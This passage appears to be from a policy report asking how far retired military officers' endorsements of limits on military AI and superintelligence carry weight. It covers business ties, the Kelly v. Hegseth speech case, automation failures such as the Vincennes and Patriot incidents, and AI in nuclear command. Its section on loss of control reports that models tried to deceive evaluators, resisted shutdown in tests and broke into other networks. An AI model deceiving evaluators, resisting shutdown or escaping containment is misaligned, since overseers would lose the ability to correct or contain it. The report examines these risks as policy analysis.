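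The timing is consistent with the letter having helped, but the dispute had already given senators a reason to act, and Reed and Kelly had little need for retired officers to persuade them that military AI was important. Drafts of their bills from before March 5 would show whether they had already settled on these limits. If a Republican on the committee accepted the rules because people like Hayden and Owens had called such limits mainstream, the letter gave that senator political cover, which would be more useful than anything the officers achieved in court.

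## Are retired officers independent and free to speak?

Retired generals in the United States often have something to gain from speaking publicly and something to fear. Their support for a weapons limit is persuasive partly because audiences assume they have neither. Most officers who retire at the highest rank go to work for companies that do business with the Pentagon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began proceedings that could have cut a retired Navy captain's rank and pension because of his public statements.

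### Jobs with arms makers and AI companies

*March of the Four–Stars* (2023), by William Hartung and Dillon Fisher of the Quincy Institute, reports that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, or 81 percent, joined the arms industry. The institute is a think tank that wants the military to play a smaller part in American foreign policy. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes the officers' jobs as executive, adviser, board member or lobbyist at companies with significant defence business. The 81 percent figure shows how common these ties are but not how strong, because it counts an adviser who attends two meetings a year the same as a full-time lobbyist.

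Officers below the top rank also take arms industry jobs. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight told a Senate committee that a count of former officials in such jobs included 43 lieutenant generals and 23 vice admirals. Nearly 90 percent of the officials counted had become registered lobbyists. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2021 that 1,700 senior officials had taken arms industry jobs over five years, according to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine.

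Some of the best-known retired commanders have joined the boards of defence companies. John Richardson, a former head of the Navy, joined Boeing's board in 2019, and Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Lockheed Martin's in 2020. AI companies have also started to recruit retired commanders. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving the service. He retired too late for the Quincy count, which also ended before most AI companies had much defence business. David Petraeus predicts AI "staff officers" by 2030. He may be right, but he is also a partner at KKR, an investment firm that owns data centres and would benefit if people believed his forecast.

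Some officers who favour restrictions also have business ties. James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon in 2012. That year he also endorsed a report by the disarmament group Global Zero, which argued that 900 nuclear warheads would be enough for deterrence. Such cuts could have served Raytheon's interests even though it was an arms company, because a country with fewer nuclear weapons might buy more of the conventional missiles and missile defences that Raytheon sold. Cartwright may have given no thought to this, but an audience has to know what a company sells before it can tell whether a director stands to gain or lose from a policy he supports.

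An undisclosed interest can make an endorsement seem like stronger evidence than it is. In the invented example of the senator and the general, the senator first put the probability that a ban would weaken the army only a little at 0.30. The general's endorsement raised it to 0.63, because the general was very unlikely (0.05) to endorse a ban that would weaken the army a lot. Now suppose the general is a director of a company that sells a substitute for the weapon, and would endorse such a ban with probability 0.15. The endorsement should then raise the senator's estimate only to 0.36, but if the general does not mention the directorship, the senator will still raise it to 0.63.

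Disclosure can also make an endorsement more valuable. Suppose the general's company makes the weapon, and the general would back a ban with probability 0.10 if the ban did little military harm and 0.01 if it did a lot. If the senator knows this, the general's endorsement should raise the senator's belief that the ban would do little harm to 0.81.

Audiences often don't learn about such ties. In 2008 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had courted more than 75 retired officers who appeared on television as military analysts. Many had connections to defence contractors, which the networks rarely mentioned. (The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the programme had broken no department rules.)

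### Why some commanders want retired officers to stay out of politics

Retired officers have routinely endorsed presidential candidates since P. X. Kelley, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, backed George H. W. Bush in the 1988 primaries, according to *Speaking Out* (2023). William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed Bill Clinton four years later. In 2016 Michael Flynn, a retired lieutenant general, joined in chants of "lock her up" at the Republican convention. CNN headlined Hillary Clinton's reply "My military endorsements are bigger than yours", as Griffiths (2019) recalls in *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is*.

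Michael Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, objected to retired senior officers acting as clearly partisan figures. Brookings' *Retired military endorsements erode public trust in the military* quotes him as calling this "a violation of the ethos and professionalism of apolitical military service". The objection is mostly about the effect on those still serving. Martin Dempsey feared that partisan generals would make presidents doubt the loyalty of their military advisers. Younger officers may also copy their example, and the public may stop seeing the armed forces as neutral, especially since many voters cannot tell serving generals from retired ones.

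Golby and Feaver's experiments support the last of these fears, since people thought less of the military after reading that it was siding with the other party. But the experiments measured only immediate reactions. In Gallup's polls, confidence in the military rose by about 15 points between 1988 and 2016, as endorsements became routine. Lasting damage is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because wars and the attacks of September 2001 also affected confidence in those years, and trust might have risen further without the endorsements.

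Candidates gain little from military endorsements. Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020) describes how Colin Powell supported Joe Biden at the 2020 conventions, while Keith Kellogg, a retired lieutenant general who advised Vice President Pence, spoke for the Republicans. Brookings argues that when both sides produce generals, the endorsements tend to cancel each other out. Some retired officers go well beyond choosing a candidate. In May 2021, 124 retired admirals and generals published a letter questioning the legitimacy of Biden's election.

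A statement on a weapons treaty is less partisan than an endorsement, because readers can check its reasons and a president of either party can use the advice. *Speaking Out* reports a survey in which retired generals and admirals broadly agreed that they should avoid partisan speech but disagreed about other kinds of political activism.

Avoiding candidates does not remove the risk. Trust in the military also fell in the experiments on President Trump's border policy, which did not ask people to vote for a candidate. Whether the parties have already taken sides on the subject probably matters more. The 1997 landmine bill had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, so a general could support it without joining a party's campaign. Limits on military AI may be losing that advantage as Democrats in Congress and the Trump administration argue over them.

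People's views on whether officers should speak out also depend on who holds power. In 2019 liberals trusted the military less than conservatives did but were more supportive of it speaking publicly on policy, largely because they distrusted Trump. A campaign cannot assume that people who welcome outspoken generals under one president will welcome them under the next.

Some officers think silence does more harm than speaking out. Gregory Newbold, a lieutenant general who had been director of operations for the Joint Staff, retired in 2002, before the invasion of Iraq. In 2006 he wrote in Time magazine that he regretted not having challenged the case for war more openly, and he joined other retired generals in calling for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to leave office. If officers who doubt a plan wait until it has failed to say so, the troops suffer the consequences. The same argument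 applies to a weapon that officers privately think is unreliable.

### The case of Senator Mark Kelly

Retired members of the regular American forces who draw retired pay remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal law. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the military's power to try a retired Marine for sexual assault, reversing a decision by Judge Richard Leon. That case did not concern speech, but in 2026 Leon had to decide whether the defence secretary could punish a retired officer for what he said.

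The officer was Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona who retired from the Navy as a captain in 2011. On November 18, 2025, he and five other Democrats in Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, released a video addressed to current members of both. "You can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said. According to Law & Crime, Trump accused the six of "seditious behavior, punishable by death". A grand jury later declined to indict the lawmakers, OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reports.

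Hegseth could act against Kelly without a grand jury. On January 5, 2026, he formally censured Kelly for conduct unbecoming an officer and told the Navy to consider reducing his retired rank, which would also reduce his pension. Hegseth accused Kelly of calling lawful operations illegal and urging troops to disobey orders, and warned Kelly that he could be prosecuted if he continued. Kelly could send a written rebuttal but could not appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Preliminarily Blocks Military Disciplinary Measures Against Senator* (2026) reprints much of Leon's account of the case.

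Cronkite News (2026) reports that none of the other five had served long enough to retire formally. Hegseth therefore had no retired rank or pension to threaten. This is a problem for campaigns because the career officers they most want to recruit are also the most vulnerable to such threats. A veteran who left after four years can usually speak with less risk, but has less authority on whether an army needs a weapon.

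The threat to rank is real. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *Lawmaker who claims to be a retired rear admiral was actually demoted*, reported that the Navy had reduced Ronny Jackson, a Republican congressman, from rear admiral to captain after an investigation of his conduct as a White House doctor. The Navy restored his rank in 2025. Kelly's case was different because the only stated basis for reviewing his rank was a letter about his public statements.

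Kelly sued, and on February 12 Leon temporarily blocked the punishment. The government relied on a line of cases, beginning with *Parker v. Levy* in 1974, that allow the military to restrict speech to preserve discipline. Leon found that those cases all involved serving personnel or speech on military bases. He reasoned that a retired officer lives largely among civilians and cannot undermine obedience as directly as a serving officer. He also thought legislators needed especially wide freedom to speak. Congress had applied military law to retirees, but he held that this did not reduce their rights under the First Amendment, which limits what Congress can do.

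The Justice Department appealed. Its brief said the ruling called into question the military's ability to maintain discipline, but conceded that retired officers "may well have greater speech rights" than serving ones, according to News From The States. At the May 7 hearing, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). The third, Karen Henderson, reasoned that if the military can court-martial retired officers, it must also be able to impose lesser penalties. Reason (2026) quotes Judge Nina Pillard as saying "there are no cases" on the speech rights of retired service members. Law360's running record of the appeal, *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al*, ends with that hearing. Within days of the hearing, Hegseth threatened a new investigation of Kelly over later remarks in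 which Kelly said he had been quoting Hegseth.

Leon's ruling protects Kelly, but other judges do not have to follow it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* says the case has broad implications for all military retirees. A retired general who says the army could manage without autonomous weapons is doing something very different from telling troops to disobey, but one who calls the use of such a weapon illegal while American forces are using it comes closer to what Hegseth punished. Arguments about military need would therefore be safer for a campaign's signatories than arguments about law, at least until the courts settle the question.

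### Whether others have fallen silent

Former military leaders who supported Kelly in court said they knew of many veterans who wanted to join public debate but were staying out because they feared official reprisal. Leon quoted this claim from their January brief, so his opinion is not separate evidence that veterans have gone quiet. Nobody has published a count of those who have.

More people signed as the case went on. Forty-one signed the January brief, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. For the appeal, Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026) lists 62 retired generals and admirals and ten former service secretaries. Leon's ruling may have reassured the newcomers, or the lawyers may have had longer to find them. The signatories called speaking out a duty and acknowledged that Hegseth might view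 their brief "with disfavor". The signature of Gary Roughead, a former head of the Navy, is more impressive because he is a director of Northrop Grumman, which depends heavily on Pentagon contracts.

Michael Hayden, William Owens, Donald Arthur and Donald Guter signed both the Kelly brief and the March letter to Congress about the Anthropic dispute. They deserve credit for their willingness to take risks, but if a small group signs most letters against the administration, each new letter is weaker evidence of what other retired officers think.

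Fear also distorts the balance of opinion that officers express in public. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 retired generals are evenly divided over a ban the government opposes, and that 20 on each side would normally speak publicly. If 10 of those 20 supporters stay quiet for fear of losing rank or pay, the audience hears 10 generals for the ban and 20 against, and may wrongly conclude that the profession opposes it by two to one. An individual endorsement could still be as informative as before.

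### Britain and France

British officers have more legal freedom once they leave. A retired regular officer generally comes under military law again only if recalled. In January 2009 Field Marshal Lord Bramall, General Lord Ramsbotham and General Sir Hugh Beach wrote to The Times that Britain's nuclear weapons were useless against the threats it faced, such as terrorism. Bramall, a former head of Britain's armed forces, was formally still on the active list, where British field marshals stay for life. All three kept their ranks. They did not change the policy, and in 2016 Parliament voted to replace the submarines that carry the weapons.

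Bramall and Ramsbotham also sat in the House of Lords as crossbenchers, who belong to no party. They could question ministers and vote on defence without supporting a party's candidates. Retired American generals have no equivalent position. The Lords publishes a register of members' outside interests. Britain also requires its most senior officers to seek approval for jobs they take within two years of leaving, and has published the official advice on those jobs. American law restricts lobbying of the Pentagon by retired generals and admirals for one or two years, depending on rank, but does not require them to list their business interests when they sign an open letter.

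France is stricter about speech. Its retired generals can remain in a reserve category that carries a duty of restraint. In 2016 the government removed Christian Piquemal, a former commander of the Foreign Legion, from the army's rolls after he took part in a banned demonstration against migrants in Calais. American law is not unique in restricting officers after they retire, though Piquemal had defied a protest ban, whereas Kelly had restated a rule of military law.

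### What signatories should disclose

Courts already require some useful disclosures in briefs. The supporters of Kelly had to state whether either side's lawyers had written any of their brief and whether anyone else had paid for it, and they answered no to both. The brief also includes a short biography of each signatory, and Roughead's mentions his seat at Northrop Grumman. Open letters seldom provide this much information.

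A campaign could print a disclosure of a line or two under each officer's name. An invented example might read: "General, US Army, retired 2019. Commanded an armoured division; no experience of developing AI. Paid adviser to a company that makes remotely piloted drones. Endorsed a Senate candidate in 2024." Readers would learn that the general knows about ground combat, left before drones dominated it, has a party preference and might profit from a ban on autonomous weapons. The disclosure should also list shares and consulting contracts, including those involving an AI company whose rivals a rule would hurt.

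The campaign should disclose in the letter who drafted it, who paid to publish it and how many officers the campaign approached, since that number affects how much the signatures prove. It should not name those who refused, since some will have done so out of fear. It should also recruit officers who have worked for presidents of both parties, and ask them to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as a set of successful trials.

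Even full disclosure by the officers who speak publicly would not show what the silent ones think. An independent polling organisation could learn more by sending every retired four-star officer the same questions, including some about business ties, and publishing only the totals. Officers could answer without risking their rank or pay, and campaigners could not choose who was asked. The results would lack the influence of a famous name, but a minister could not dismiss them as the opinions of a few generals picked by the campaign.

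## Does military authority extend to loss of control over advanced AI?

The main doubt about using officers to warn of loss of control over advanced AI is their expertise. A retired general who discloses every business tie and speaks without fear may still know little about the subject. The warning combines several claims, and military experience supports some of them much better than others.

### Five claims and who can judge them

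| Claim | What soldiers know about it | Who else knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex automated systems fail in combat | They have operated these systems and investigated the failures | Engineers |
| Speed leaves people too little time to judge | They have made decisions under that pressure | Psychologists who study decisions |
| Rivals' fears of each other drive races | They have planned against rivals' forces | Historians and intelligence analysts |
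| States could verify an agreement | Some have inspected missile bases | Arms control inspectors and chip designers |
| Future AI may resist correction | Very little | AI researchers |

A campaign on loss of control needs the last claim, because if future systems always accept correction, the first two describe accidents that better design and training can reduce.

Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that advanced models have tried to deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal testing. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 10 percent. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports the break-ins but doubts that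 they show malice, comparing them to a test in which a guided missile veers off course.

A career in command does not help anyone choose between these interpretations. Officers who have run cyber operations are a partial exception, because they know how hard it is to remove an intruder from a network. They could judge whether people could contain an AI system that had escaped, but not how likely a system is to try to escape.

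### Three cases from air defence and early warning

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one crew member reported a military code, and others told the captain that the plane was descending. The captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff. Navy investigators concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted accurate data to fit the attack they expected.

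The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 trusted computers that were wrong. One battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification signal was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, the Patriot system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire because the system was in an automatic mode. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

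Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom campaigners against autonomous weapons cite, did not trust his computers. On September 26, 1983, they reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

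Officers who have worked with automated weapons can explain why a person in charge of a machine may still not control what happens. The Vincennes crew misread accurate data and the Patriot crews accepted faulty data, so a rule that only requires a human decision is a weak safeguard. But neither Aegis nor Patriot resisted human control, and after each accident the armed forces could investigate, rewrite the software and retrain the crews. Losing control of an advanced AI would remove the chance to make such corrections, and we can't estimate how likely that is from these cases.

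*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that military planes were in the air and armed personnel were planning to board before the military discovered the error. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". People were in charge throughout, and the chatbot had only supplied a false fact.

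The other event was a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February, which killed an estimated 120 children. Military Times reports that American forces struck over 1,000 targets within 24 hours of the war's start, using software that generated strike coordinates. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working at once. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the main failures investigators found were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. Both could have happened without AI. A retired targeting officer could still tell Congress how long a proper check takes, and so what pace leaves no time for one.

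### AI in nuclear command

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to having a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over that decision (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Russia did not join either statement, and neither is legally binding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write a similar rule into American law.

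Commanders accept the principle of human control while bringing AI into the work around nuclear decisions. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that AI and data analytics "improve our deterrence posture", but that AI must never make commanders' decisions for them. His successor said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse large flows of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes both commanders in warning that faster operations may weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, told Wired in 2025 that AI was "like electricity" and would find its way into everything.

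The agreement on launch decisions may therefore protect less than it seems to. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this agreement draws attention away from a harder problem. If AI shapes the information that reaches leaders, whether from nuclear warning systems or from conventional sensors and intelligence, it may give them false confidence in what they know. The report about the Chinese ship gave military planners false confidence for a time. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning is unlikely to discover that software misread a sensor several steps earlier.

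Former nuclear commanders can speak with more authority than almost anyone about how nuclear warnings are handled. They know who passes a warning to whom and where a mistake could go unnoticed. They could support a rule requiring people to confirm an apparent attack through two independent sources without predicting anything about superintelligence. Such a rule would close off one route to catastrophe, but it would not make an advanced AI system easier to correct.

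### What military figures have said about loss of control

General Paul Selva raised a related concern in July 2017, when he was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military should keep the ethical rules of war, or it might unleash "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". He also said it was unreasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. Selva was answering a question about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He was talking about machines that armed forces would choose to build and release, and he did not predict that an AI system would defeat attempts to shut it down.

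Admiral Michael Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who objected to partisan generals, signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, notes that Mullen served under both Republican and Democratic administrations.

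*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026), names 25 signatories, of whom Mullen is the only retired senior officer. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, who also signed, are former junior officers, but the announcement presents neither as a military figure. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists more names but no other general or admiral. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures, which may include officers it has not publicised. By comparison, fifteen retired generals and admirals signed the 1996 landmine letter, and about sixty signed that year's international nuclear statement.

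The announcement includes comments from eleven signatories but none from Mullen, so a senator cannot tell whether he signed because of his military experience or simply as a worried citizen. This is less of a problem because the statement leaves scientists to judge whether superintelligence is safe, so a signatory only has to believe that governments should wait for their answer.

Veterans of other ranks have drawn on their service more directly. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), a retired Air Force colonel's column on a conservative website, applies the lessons of nuclear policy to AI. *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* (Santomauro, 2026) draws on service in submarines, where crews learn to report bad news quickly. The US Navy lost the submarine Thresher and all 129 men aboard in 1963. Within months it created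 the SUBSAFE safety programme, and it has never lost a submarine that the programme certified.

SUBSAFE is a good example of how an organisation can learn to report its own mistakes, and a submariner is well qualified to recommend it. But inspectors who certify a hull know what water pressure does to steel. Nobody has a comparable understanding of advanced AI, so AI inspectors would not know what to certify.

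Other appeals in 2026 were either about weapons or did not come mainly from the military. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked Congress in June to keep humans in control of lethal decisions. According to Deseret News (2026), the August letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed several similar calls to slow AI down until people can be sure of staying in control. There still seems to be no letter on loss of control written for retired commanders to sign, like the one on landmines.

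Worry about humans losing control of AI is not unusual among security officials. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, describes a survey in which dozens of them put the chance of this at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of all respondents worked, or had worked, for the Defense Department, though many of its employees are civilians. The survey makes it easier for an officer to raise the subject without seeming eccentric, but it is weak evidence that 10 percent is the right figure.

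### The argument from competition with China

Other military figures think falling behind is the greater danger. Hill and Gerras, the Army War College professors who want the United States to match the lethal AI they expect from China, warn against confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models. Officials told CNN that the country could not risk falling behind a rival it might have to fight.

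In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026), a retired Army major general, argues that America cannot fight the AI arms race on technology it does not control. Dees means control by the United States, while people who fear loss of control are asking whether anyone will control the technology. An audience could easily miss the difference because both warnings use the word "control", but Dees's warning leads to a call for faster progress.

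An invented calculation shows which parts of the argument about China a soldier can inform. Suppose that racing would give the United States an 80 percent chance of staying ahead of China, compared with 50 percent if it proceeded carefully. Suppose racing would also raise the chance of loss of control from 2 to 10 percent. Count a Chinese lead as a harm of 1 and loss of control as a harm of *L*. The expected harm is then:

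- racing: 0.10 × *L* + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.10*L* + 0.18
- proceeding carefully: 0.02 × *L* + 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.02*L* + 0.49

Racing is the better choice only if *L* is below about 3.9, meaning that losing control would be less than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. If racing raised the chance of losing control to only 3 percent, it would be the better choice for any *L* below about 30. Generals can help estimate how bad a Chinese lead would be. But the choice also depends heavily on how much racing adds to the risk of losing control, and a senator has to ask AI researchers about that.

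Soldiers know how fear of a rival drives an arms race, but they have sometimes caused that fear by overestimating the rival. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence gave some of the highest estimates of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. Officers have to plan for the worst a rival might do, so a retired general may overestimate China's progress in AI.

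The calculation assumes that China will race whatever the United States does. An agreement could change that if each side could check what the other was doing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning from the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

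For AI, Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors could find data centres by their buildings and power supplies, and check records of how the chips had been used. But access that reassures one side may also expose the other's secrets, and a country that expected to gain a lasting monopoly by being first would have no reason to declare its training runs.

Some officers have experience verifying arms treaties. In 1988 the Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency under an Army general to check Soviet compliance with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its veterans know what a host government tries to hide and how inspectors can find it anyway. But it takes a computer scientist to judge whether a chip's records can prove what someone trained on it.

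American policy currently leaves little room for a verified agreement. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN that October, called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". But in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue may cover much more than superintelligence, since Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that the phrase is Trump's new label for AI. Lonergan points out that neither arrangement limits anything or includes verification, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures.

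Naval officers negotiated one of those measures, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the American and Soviet navies met regularly to review it. Retired admirals could therefore advise on who should answer a call from the other side and how quickly.

### Comparison with landmines and nuclear weapons

Both sides of the landmine debate accepted that mines maimed people, and they argued about whether the military benefit was worth it. Experts still disagree about whether harm from loss of control over advanced AI will happen, and there are no casualty records or wounded veterans to testify about it.

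Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in one respect, because campaigners were also trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened. But the effects of a nuclear explosion were well known, and Lee Butler had commanded the forces he criticised. Private companies develop the most advanced AI, and no general has had comparable command over it. The companies' researchers and executives have that kind of inside experience instead. When they warn about their own products, they speak against their own interests, as Butler did.

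Private development also changes who can block a restriction. The army owned the mines that President Clinton considered giving up, so the objections of the Joint Chiefs carried great weight. A ban on superintelligence would mainly bind companies, which have their own lobbyists and investors. The military would influence the decision mostly through the argument about China.

The landmine generals could say that mines were "not essential", but few officers would say that about AI. The superintelligence statement is easier for them to support because its organisers say they welcome controllable tools for specific problems. Commanders are qualified to judge military utility, so a retired one could testify that forces need machines that carry out orders, and that a system nobody can control has little military use however intelligent it is. The developers would reply that they intend to solve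 the control problem first, and that the military value would then be enormous. An officer could not refute that without help from AI researchers.

### Audiences and requests

Campaigns probably don't need retired officers to create public support. In a national poll that the institute released with the superintelligence statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the lack of regulation at the time.

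Officers may have more influence with Republican legislators and security officials who worry most about China. One immediate audience is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in autumn 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Wasinger and Yang write that it has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and that its work reportedly covers how to report AI incidents. Retired commanders have long experience of reporting accidents and near misses, and could also help with the incident channel to China, where joint proposals might be more persuasive than American ones. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* has one American and one Chinese author, and retired officers from both countries could write together in the same way.

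Two proposals before Congress need different witnesses. One bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Military officers could testify usefully on it because they know from weapons' abort switches that the signal may not get through, and that someone needs the authority to send it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to halt AI development altogether, according to Biddle. AI researchers would be the better witnesses on that proposal because the case for a halt depends much more on whether future systems will resist correction.

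The experiment described earlier would show whether voters find generals more persuasive than scientists on this subject. Influence on officials would be visible in specific decisions. If the task force adopts a reporting rule that only retired officers had proposed, the officers probably influenced it. A Republican legislator's decision to support the kill-switch bill after a private briefing from a former commander would also be evidence, if the legislator's staff confirmed that the briefing was the reason.

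Researchers could also test the officers' judgement. Before each new round of shutdown tests, they could ask retired commanders, AI researchers and experienced forecasters to predict how often the models will resist, then score the predictions. They could do the same for failures in military exercises that use AI. If the commanders predicted the exercises well but did no better than the other groups on the shutdown tests, campaigns should ask them to speak about military accidents and have others speak about whether models resist shutdown.
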